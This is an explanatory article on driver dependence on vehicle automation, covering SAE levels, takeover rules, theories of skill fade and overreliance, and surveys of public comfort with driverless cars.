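# Automation dependence and loss of human control in vehicle automation

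## How drivers and automated systems share control

Vehicle automation is the use of sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle for long stretches, alongside a driver or in place of one. Most cars with such systems still require a person to supervise or take over for part of every trip. Drivers come to rely on the automation, which can leave them inattentive, confused or out of practice when they have to intervene. Driverless fleets raise the related question of what a city would do if its automated vehicles stopped and too few people remained to drive in their place.

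A commuter on a German motorway in 2025 might drive a car with two automated systems. She drives down the slip road herself and, once in lane, switches on a motorway assistant, which steers and keeps a set distance from the car ahead at up to 130 km/h. She may take her hands off the wheel, but she must watch the road, and a camera tracks her eyes to check that she does. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2.

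Twenty minutes later, traffic slows to a crawl. The second system becomes available below 60 km/h, and she switches it on and starts reading her email on the car's screen. The car now does all the driving and she may look away, an arrangement known as conditional automation, or Level 3. The system works only in slow traffic, so when the jam clears, a chime and a flashing symbol signal her to resume control. This signal is the takeover request. The email disappears from the screen, and she looks up, works out where the other cars are, takes the wheel, and drives the last few kilometres by hand. Her takeover time is the interval between the takeover request and her first deliberate steering or pedal input. Her time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the system stops driving or reaches its limit.

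### Levels of automation

The level numbers come from SAE International, an association of engineers that first issued its scale in 2014. The revised scale in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in two ways.

| Level | Who watches the road? | Who acts when the system reaches its limit? |
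|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (partial automation) | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| Level 3 (conditional automation) | The system | The driver, after a takeover request |
| Level 4 (high automation) | The system | The system, which reaches a safe state without human help |

The difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is harder to see because a person may have to drive in both. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, a person at Level 3 must drive when prompted so that the trip stays safe, while a person at Level 4 may have to drive only to reach the destination.

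SAE assigns a level to the feature running at a given moment, so the commuter's car operated at Level 2 for part of the trip and Level 3 for another part. The level also describes the role that designers expect the person to perform, whatever the person actually does. Only observation can establish whether people perform that role. SAE gives the example of a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and then stops watching the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

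Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to work in. This domain can be narrow. For example, BMW's Level 3 system worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and not in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

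*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' approval rule for Level 3 motorway systems, sets different timing for takeover requests depending on whether the car's route or surroundings will take it outside its domain at a point known in advance. If the limit is known in advance, as with a motorway exit on the route, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. If the limit is unexpected, as with roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The time the driver has to take over then depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect the problem.

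After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before beginning the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. In ten seconds a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule now permits. The manoeuvre reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in the lane it was using.

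A Level 4 system is designed never to rely on a person to make the vehicle safe. Under the definitions that SAE publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (iTeh Standards), an automatic stop does not by itself make a system Level 4. Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided where there is a clear hard shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so everywhere they are designed to operate. Even a Level 2 car may stop itself when its driver ignores repeated warnings.

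Level 3 still restricts what the driver can do. Under the UN rule, the car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in every 30 seconds. A driver can meet these requirements while reading but not while sleeping.

### Three meanings of dependence

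People use the word "dependence" for at least three things in this field, and they develop on very different timescales.

One form of dependence is reliance in the moment, when the driver leaves a task to the system while it is running. The system is meant to be used this way, and at Level 3 the driver has permission to do so. Reliance becomes overreliance when the driver trusts the system with more than it can do, typically by failing to monitor a Level 2 system. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations' approval rule for Level 2 systems, predicts in its introduction that overreliance will get worse as the technology improves, because drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less closely, to the point of confusing it with full automation. The regulation uses this forecast to justify its safeguards but offers no measurements to support it.

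Skill fade is a lasting loss of driving ability through lack of practice. It would show only when the automation is off. For example, a commuter who has let the car drive on motorways for five years might have to merge by hand in heavy rain, and she could drive worse than she once did even if she were fully alert. A driver who looks at a phone in a Level 2 car is inattentive but may have lost no skill.

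Systemic dependence occurs when a whole transport system relies so heavily on automation that human drivers cannot compensate if it fails. It can arise even when no individual is careless or out of practice. Suppose driverless taxis replace most of a city's taxi drivers, who find other work. If a software fault then halts the fleet, passengers are stranded even if they can drive well, because the city no longer has the spare drivers and cars.

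### How drivers lose control

Loss of control also takes several forms, and the commuter's trip could have gone wrong in any of them.

A driver travelling at 120 km/h with a Level 2 assistant on may stop paying attention. If the assistant then fails to recognise an object in the lane, she will get no warning, because a system cannot signal a problem it has not detected. This is called a silent failure, and at Level 2 the driver's own watching is the main protection against it. Cameras help to keep her eyes on the road, but UN regulators acknowledge in the Level 2 rule that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether she is mentally engaged in driving.

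She might instead have been wrong about which system was running. After the jam clears, she takes the wheel, drives for a minute and switches the assistance back on. At the higher speed she gets Level 2. The car steers itself as it did in the jam, and she goes back to her email with her hands in her lap, believing the car is responsible for the driving. This is mode confusion, which differs from plain inattention because her behaviour would have been proper in the mode she thought she was in. Often the only immediate sign of which mode is on is a symbol or a coloured light on the dashboard.

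A driver who knows it is her turn to drive and responds at once may still run out of time. If she has been reading, she has to look up, understand the traffic and choose an action before she can steer or brake usefully. Experiments show that the time this takes varies considerably. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 36 metres every second while she does this.

A single crash can involve all of these problems, which makes it hard to say afterwards which one mattered most. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An alarm that gets a distracted driver to look back at the road will not help a driver who is alert but has two seconds to avoid a stationary lorry.

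### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 2 has become ordinary equipment. In China, 70.5% of new passenger vehicles had it by July 2026, according to an industry ministry figure in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Hands-free versions are also spreading. Ford's BlueCruise costs about $50 a month in the United States, and Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" on privately owned cars is also Level 2 despite its name, as Free Malaysia Today's *Ford to offer its first eyes-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) notes. Mercedes-Benz is bringing hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) to the United States. According to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, a first group of Californian customers will get it in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027. Manufacturers often market the most capable of these products as "Level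 2+" or "Level 2++", but SAE's scale has no such grades, and drivers must watch the road as they would in any other Level 2 car.

Level 4 automation exists mainly in robotaxis, driverless taxis that companies operate within set areas of some cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports growing fleets on three continents and a fully driverless service that recently opened on the Las Vegas Strip. Robotaxi passengers have no driving duties, so the open questions are about the fleets' safety record and what happens when the cars stop.

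Level 3 automation is rare. In early 2026, the two manufacturers that sold it in Germany, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, both left it out of the updated versions of their flagship saloons.

Mercedes withdrew its Drive Pilot system first, in January. The system worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways. In the United States, it worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in daylight and good weather, and cost $2,500 a year. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* quotes Mercedes spokesperson Tobias Mueller, who said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers when a much more useful one would follow in two or three years. *Autonomous Driving*, heise's German report on both withdrawals, attributes the Mercedes decision to lack of interest.

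BMW confirmed in March that it would drop its Personal Pilot L3, introduced two years earlier, because demand was too low to make it profitable. The Level 3 system cost about €6,000 and stopped working above 60 km/h, while a hands-free Level 2 system on another BMW model costs €1,450 and works up to 130 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. These differences explain much of the low demand. Level 3 costs more to build because it needs additional sensors and duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies, so that a single fault cannot leave the car out of control while the driver is looking elsewhere. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that not every customer would pay for this hardware, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

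Neither company cited failed takeovers as a reason for withdrawing its system. S&P Global analysts, who reviewed the withdrawals in April 2026, judged that the early systems worked technically but were not commercially viable. They also noted that the manufacturer becomes liable while a Level 3 system is driving, and that few countries had written the UN rule into national law. The withdrawals are therefore evidence about cost and usefulness, but only weak evidence for or against the safety of handovers, because few people bought these systems and those who did could use them only in limited conditions. The withdrawals also mean that, for the next few years, most drivers of automated cars will be supervising a Level 2 system at full motorway speed.

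China moved cautiously the other way. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry gave conditional approval to two Level 3 electric saloons, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* sets out the terms: up to 80 km/h on designated fast roads in Beijing, up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and approved pilot operators only. Members of the public could book a ride but could not drive the cars. Xinhua reported that the Arcfox fleet had covered a little over 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, roughly what a dozen private cars cover in a year. With so little driving, and none of it by ordinary owners, the pilot does not show how owners would handle takeover requests.

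Several manufacturers still intend to sell Level 3 to the public. Changan's general manager expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026), and Ford and General Motors have announced systems for 2028. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company is developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). BMW is continuing development, although Post expects Level 3 to remain uncommon and advanced Level 2 systems to become the norm in the mass market.

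## Theories of why automation makes people dependent

Theories of dependence on automation predate automated cars. They come mostly from psychologists and engineers who studied industrial plants, power stations and cockpits, where a machine handled routine control and a person remained to handle problems. These researchers broadly agree that when a machine does the routine work well, the person can become less able to take over. They disagree about how large this effect is outside the laboratory, and whether it comes from the amount of automation or its design.

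### The ironies of automation

The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It draws on other researchers' studies of operators and on general findings about memory and attention.

One theory is that designers who see human operators as unreliable and inefficient automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. On a motorway, for example, holding a lane in light traffic is easy to automate, but handling roadworks with two conflicting sets of lane markings is hard, so the system takes over the lane-keeping and the driver still has to handle the roadworks.

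Automation also deprives people of the practice they need to handle hard cases. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. After a long spell of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator then also struggles to interpret a swing in output, because either a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction could have caused it. A driver who takes the wheel and feels the car veer has the same difficulty. When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation demands more skill than usual from someone who is out of practice.

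People also find it harder to recall how a process behaves when they seldom use what they know, and classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to help. Knowledge of the process's current state disappears much faster. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for that state, but someone who must take over quickly from a machine has to act on minimal information. A driver looking up from an email is in this position even if her driving skill is intact.

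Bainbridge considered it close to impossible for people to monitor automation effectively. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system might steer against the pull of a soft tyre, so that the driver feels nothing unusual until the system can no longer correct for it.

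Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Private drivers get no such training. In Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, the researcher Ben Morrison points out that pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take manual control, while drivers have seconds. Pilots also retrain and requalify when airlines add new automation, which drivers do not have to do when their cars gain it.

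Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to cars better than others. She doubted that people could check a machine installed because it made better decisions than they did. This is less of a problem in a car, because a driver can usually see whether it is drifting out of its lane. Traffic also gives a driver more to watch than an unchanging control panel gives an operator. Losing track of the current situation is probably more serious in a car, because the driver has so little time to catch up.

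*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning during two drives. In one drive, people read message signs along the road, which kept their eyes on the scene ahead. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. They took longer to resume control and left their lane more often after failures in the second drive. Because the drives differed in where people were looking, the result supports the claim about current knowledge but does not test the effect of lost practice.

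In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) group Bainbridge's warnings into four problems: poor vigilance, difficult takeovers, loss of skill and excessive trust. Their example from driving is adaptive cruise control, which can leave drivers less aware of hazards and slower to respond to them. Excessive trust is the problem Bainbridge developed least, and later writers gave it much more attention.

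### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided human interaction with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

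A commuter who reads email while her Level 3 system drives in a traffic jam is using it properly. Doing the same with a Level 2 system is misuse, and turning off lane-keeping because it keeps beeping is disuse.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate warning system can produce many of them when hazards are rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of hazards but also sounds in 1% of harmless situations, and one situation in 1,000 is hazardous. Over 1,000 situations, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones, which gives a driver some reason to switch it off. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed hazards without considering how rare the hazards are.

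Disuse can also have a motive that a designer would miss. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. This looked like disuse to the managers, but it may also have kept the operators in practice.

The category of abuse shifts some responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer. It resembles the first step of Bainbridge's argument, in which the person is left with the tasks the machine cannot do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. Their scheme classifies behaviour better than it predicts it. Trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but Parasuraman and Riley thought prediction was difficult because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

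Norman (1990), in *The “problem” of automation*, had already blamed poor feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. He argued that a well-designed system would assume that errors will occur and keep the operator continually informed. On this view, a car could do most of the driving without leaving its driver unprepared, if it showed her when it was having trouble. The debate over whether the driver and system should continuously share the steering comes partly from this disagreement about the cause.

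### The lumberjack hypothesis

The lumberjack hypothesis, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, takes the opposite side from Norman and can be tested by experiment. It predicts that a higher degree of automation will improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but worsen performance when it fails. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes over later stages. A blind-spot warning light therefore has a lower degree of automation than a system that changes lanes by itself.

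In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the hypothesis mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked those degrees from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, counting statistically non-significant differences as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

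In 16 experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average correlation of +0.51. In nine experiments, it was associated with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation as automation increased (−0.29) and showed a weak tendency to report less workload (−0.24).

The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although only two of the six experiments measured the latter. Level 2 and Level 3 systems are well past the point where automation starts to select actions, since they choose the steering and braking and also carry them out.

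Using rankings let the researchers combine very different tasks, but it discarded the size of each effect. The correlations show that performance after a failure tends to get worse as automation increases. They do not show whether people fail slightly more often or ten times as often, and a judgement about safety depends on that.

The main objection, raised by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of those four, one found the predicted benefit in routine work. Only one measured how people coped after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

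In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the same two researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), then had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Contrary to the hypothesis, the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. The predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

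Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, but they disputed this test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed, while the automated system that guided the crew through its procedures kept working and could easily help them deal with the broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and it assessed awareness by asking which readings were important, whereas the hypothesis concerns whether operators know the current values. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of touch did fit the hypothesis. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect differences in how well crews handled failures. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for complex real work.

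Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation* provides some further support for the sceptics. In a complex control task, perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, disruption to the work does not necessarily mean that the automation itself has failed, so this result has the same weakness as the nuclear one.

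It is unclear which group of participants motorists resemble more. Motorists have had years of driving practice, while the students had no such long practice at their laboratory tasks. But motorists have little or no training in supervising automation and no crew to help them.

### A break-even calculation

Automation can make driving safer even if the lumberjack hypothesis is right, because it leaves fewer occasions on which a person can fail. The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Call any situation in which a human must act to prevent harm an "event", and assume for now that every failure does the same amount of harm. Then:

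Harm per distance = events per distance × chance that the human fails at each event

Suppose a driver without automation faces 100 events and fails to handle 2% of them, or two. Automation then handles 90 of the events and leaves ten to the driver. If she has become so inattentive or out of practice that she fails at 20% of those ten, she still fails twice, as often as she did without automation.

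If automation divides the number of events by *k* and multiplies the chance of failure by *m*, it multiplies harm by *m*/*k*, so it reduces harm only when *m* is smaller than *k*. In this example *k* is 10, so the break-even chance of failure is ten times 2%, or 20%.

| Case | Events | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Automation at break-even | 10 | 20% | 2 |
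| Better warnings keep the driver alert | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Better system, driver no less attentive | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Better system, driver much less attentive | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Automation adds five events of its own | 15 | 20% | 3 |

The last case could arise if a takeover request, or a driver's confusion about which mode is active, created a danger that would not exist in manual driving. The break-even chance of failure falls from 20% to 10% if a failure under automation does twice as much harm, perhaps because the driver does not brake at all before a collision.

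The human failure rate also cannot exceed 100%, so with a manual failure rate of 2%, *m* cannot exceed 50. A system that cut the number of events by a factor of more than 50 would therefore reduce harm even if the human failed every time, as long as the failures were no more severe.

Part of the rise in failure may occur because automation leaves drivers with harder events, rather than because they become dependent. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 events were easy, with a 1% chance of failure each, and ten were hard, with an 11% chance each. The expected number of failures is 0.9 from the easy events and 1.1 from the hard ones, or two in total. If automation removes the easy events, the driver's failure rate rises from 2% to 11% even though she is as good as before, and expected failures fall from 2 to 1.1. Inattention or lost skill would cancel this benefit only if it raised her failure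 rate further, from 11% to 20%. Comparing failure rates before and after automation will therefore exaggerate the decline in drivers' performance unless the events are equally difficult.

Skill fade could instead lower the break-even chance of failure, because it also affects the driving that people still do by hand. If automation covers half the distance and the driver's failure rate on the other half rises from 2% to 2.5%, the manual half produces 1.25 failures instead of one. To keep the total at two, the automated half can cause at most 0.75 failures over its five events, so its break-even chance of failure drops from 20% to 15%.

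### The incentive to keep a skill

The calculation so far holds the driver's chance of failure fixed, but she has some influence over it. She could drive by hand every week to stay in practice, which takes time and effort. Whether this is worthwhile for her depends on how often she will need the skill and who bears the consequences if she lacks it.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that regular practice costs her €120 a year and keeps her chance of failure at each event at 2% instead of 20%. An average failure costs €1,000, of which she bears half and other road users and insurance customers bear the rest. If she faces ten events a year, practice prevents 1.8 failures and saves her €900, so she practises. If better automation reduces this to one event a year, practice prevents 0.18 failures. That saves €180 in total but only €90 for her, which is less than the practice costs, so she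 stops.

If automation improved tenfold again, practice would save only €18 in total, so it would not be worth €120 to anyone. Some loss of skill is therefore a sensible response to better technology. It becomes a problem in the middle range, where practice would benefit society but no longer pays for the individual.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, develop a fuller model of this choice. It concerns an organisation whose staff look for errors alongside an automated checker. The model rests on several assumptions:

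- Human skill and the checker supply independent evidence, and staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work.
- Staff lose 15% of their skill each period. Practice and training rebuild it from the next period, at a cost.
- The checker is out of service a fifth of the time, often for long spells, and everyone knows when it is out.
- The organisation foresees all this and minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and of undetected errors.

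With the numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

where *K* is the skill of the staff, *G* is the contribution of the checker (zero when it is out of service) and 0.25 is what people without special training contribute. The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Extra evidence adds less and less to this probability as the total grows. When the checker is excellent, a little more human skill catches hardly any additional errors, and the organisation has less reason to pay for it.

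In the illustration, an organisation with the weakest of three checkers keeps all its routine practice and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works. When the checker first fails after a long working spell, staff detect 75.0%. An organisation with the strongest checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it has dropped routine practice, and detection falls to 21.5% when the checker first fails. Staff then begin to relearn, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations narrows to about six percentage points.

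Even so, the organisation with the strongest checker misses only 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. As in a favourable outcome of the break-even calculation, the fallback is worse but total harm is lower.

An organisation detects fewer errors when others bear part of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors at the start of an interruption, while one that bears only 30% of the harm lets its skill decline further and detects 23%.

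The model describes organisations, and it fits drivers better at some levels of automation than at others. In the model, human skill is useful while the checker works, just as a driver's monitoring is useful at Level 2. At Level 3, the driver matters mainly after a takeover request. Gan and Gan note that if people mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, although their skill would count for less in a calculation of expected harm because failures would be rarer.

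Two other differences make the driver's position worse. An organisation can relearn during a long interruption, but a driving emergency is over in seconds, so only initial performance counts. The model also assumes that people know the checker has failed and leaves out inattention, which excludes the silent failures that worry road-safety researchers most. Its numbers therefore can't be used to estimate crash rates, but the model does show that skill can decline under good automation even when everyone involved is rational and attentive.

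### When no human fallback is needed

All these theories assume that someone may have to take over. One objection is that people no longer have a reason to keep the skill once a system needs no human fallback.

Bainbridge accepted that a machine should shut a process down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. In her view, a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the possible harm is unacceptable, they should not build the process. Gan and Gan likewise find that people may not need to keep any skill in reserve if a second checker is available or if the organisation can safely delay its decision or suspend the service.

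The objection therefore holds for a Level 4 car within its operational design domain, where a passenger's driving skill does not make the trip safer. But the argument depends on the car being able to stop safely, for example by pulling into a side street rather than stopping in a live motorway lane.

Loss of driving skill matters at Levels 2 and 3, where the driver is the fallback by definition. It can also matter in a privately owned Level 4 car, whose owner may still have to drive outside its operating domain. The owner would have time to prepare, but would have only whatever skill remained. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Most of today's drivers likewise learned in cars they had to drive themselves. Someone who learns in a highly automated car may never acquire the skill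 that the theories describe as fading.

Systemic dependence is a different problem, because a city loses its transport if a whole fleet stops at once, even if every car stops safely. Gan and Gan show why the city needs a reserve of qualified drivers and can't rely on training replacements after an outage begins. Suppose a city needs 1,000 emergency drivers throughout a long outage, loses 10% of its qualified pool each month, and cannot use new trainees until four months after the outage begins. To have 1,000 drivers left just before the trainees are ready, it must start with about 1,372.

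## Surveys of why people resist giving up control

The theories of dependence concern people who already use automation, but most people have never ridden in a driverless car, and most tell pollsters they would be uneasy in one. Researchers have offered several explanations for this unease, ranging from a personal need for control to worry about taxi drivers' jobs. Some are much better supported than others, and nearly all the evidence comes from one-time questionnaires.

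### Current attitudes

The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who answered "not at all". Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

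The polling company YouGov asked a similar question in eight countries. Britons were the most wary, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, and Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* gives the full results:

| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 14% |
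| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| United States | 31% | 63% | 42% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 32% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 32% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 34% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 37% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 47% |

The results depend partly on the answer options, so a gap of a few points between polling companies means little. YouGov found that 31% of Americans were comfortable, and Pew found 23%. For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 25% were comfortable riding alone.

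Trends are more informative when one organisation repeats its own question, as AAA, the American motoring association, has done by asking drivers whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were afraid fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in December 2017, then rose after a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle in March 2018. The share was 55% in 2022 and jumped to 68% in 2023, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. It had fallen to 61% by January 2025 (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025), about the same as in December 2017.

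The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey series that distinguishes between levels of automation. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on roughly 1,800 to 2,200 people a year. The Colorado Department of Transportation, in a summary with the same title, reports that drivers' preferences moved towards Level 2 automation, which drivers have to supervise. Comfort with fully automated trains rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars fell.

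People can also expect a technology to spread without wanting it themselves. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 31% of Americans thought driverless cars would be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018. The share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%, and 73% still preferred a car they drive themselves, as James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

Cox Automotive, which sells services to the car trade, published more favorable results in October 2026. Scripps News reports that 55% of Americans in its survey were open to using robotaxis and that familiarity with autonomous vehicles had grown from 40% in 2016 to 58%. That growth was probably not steady. An earlier Cox release, *Autonomous Vehicles Face Consumer Attitude Problem*, put awareness of Level 4 vehicles at 64% in 2018, while the share of people who found them appealing had dropped from 30%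 to 17%. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) similarly reports that awareness was growing faster than confidence in June 2026.

### Why polls disagree about how many people have ridden

Pew found that 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car, while Cox found 18%. Three other polls, including one by YouGov, found between 5% and 10%.

| Poll | Date | What people reported | Share |
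|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | June 2025 | Having been a passenger in one | 5% |
| Gallup | October 2025 | Having ever ridden in a driverless car | 10% |
| Pew | February 2026 | That they "ever ride" in a driverless car | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | Having ridden in an autonomous vehicle | 7% |
| Cox | October 2026 | Having used a robotaxi | 18% |

The growth of robotaxi services during 2026 cannot account for most of the gap between the surveys. A rise from 5% to 18% would mean about 35 million new adult riders in eight months, on services that operated in little more than a dozen cities. Gallup's higher figure of 10% also came four months before Pew's 5%.

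The question's wording probably affects the answers. "Do you ever ride?" sounds like a question about habits, so someone who rode in a robotaxi once on holiday might say no. Others may say yes because they once sat in a friend's Tesla while it steered itself, even though that is Level 2 automation and the car has a driver.

Differences in who was sampled may matter more. Pew drew on a standing panel that represents the whole adult population. Neither Scripps News nor Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* reports the size of the Cox sample or how Cox recruited it. A sample with too many young, well-paid city dwellers would overstate the share of people who have ridden. Careless answers also inflate estimates of rare experiences. If the true share is 5% and one respondent in ten ticks yes or no at random, the survey will show 9.5%. Two large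 national surveys from the same weeks found 5% to 7%, so that is the best estimate for early 2026.

### Wanting control and fearing its loss

In *Acceptance of automated vehicles*, Weigl, Nees and colleagues (2022) tested whether the people who refuse driverless cars are those who generally like to be in charge. The 114 German drivers and 601 Americans in the study filled in an established 20-item scale of desire for control, with statements such as "I enjoy having control over my own destiny", and a 24-item scale of acceptance of self-driving cars.

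Overall scores for desire for control and acceptance were unrelated in both countries. The only link was a weak one among the Germans, on a shortened acceptance scale. Contrary to expectation, people who wanted more control were slightly more accepting. The American sample of 601 had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.11, which would explain about 1% of the variation in acceptance, so the study could have missed a tiny effect but probably not a large one. Women were less accepting than men in both countries, but they also scored lower on desire for control, so a stronger desire for control cannot explain their lower acceptance.

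These results sharpen a puzzle from earlier research. In interviews, people repeatedly said they did not want to hand over control, but when the same research teams measured desire for control in a survey, it usually failed to predict acceptance. One likely reason is that almost everyone wants an override. *AV acceptance declining, says Cox survey* (Billington, 2018) reports that 84% of 1,250 US consumers wanted the option of manual control. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong. A wish that nearly everyone shares may help explain why comfort is low overall, but it cannot explain why some people accept the technology and others refuse it.

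A feeling about a particular machine may also matter more than a general trait. *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2026) develops separate measures of two feelings that earlier researchers had treated as one. Roughly, autonomy is deciding things for oneself, and personal control is being able to affect what happens. A robotaxi passenger who chooses the destination but cannot brake has kept much of their autonomy but lost personal control. In separate survey samples, perceived loss of autonomy mattered more when a machine took over shopping, and perceived loss of personal control mattered more when it took over driving. If this is right, letting passengers choose the route or the music will reassure them less than a button that stops the car. We cannot infer from this ranking how much such a button would reduce resistance.

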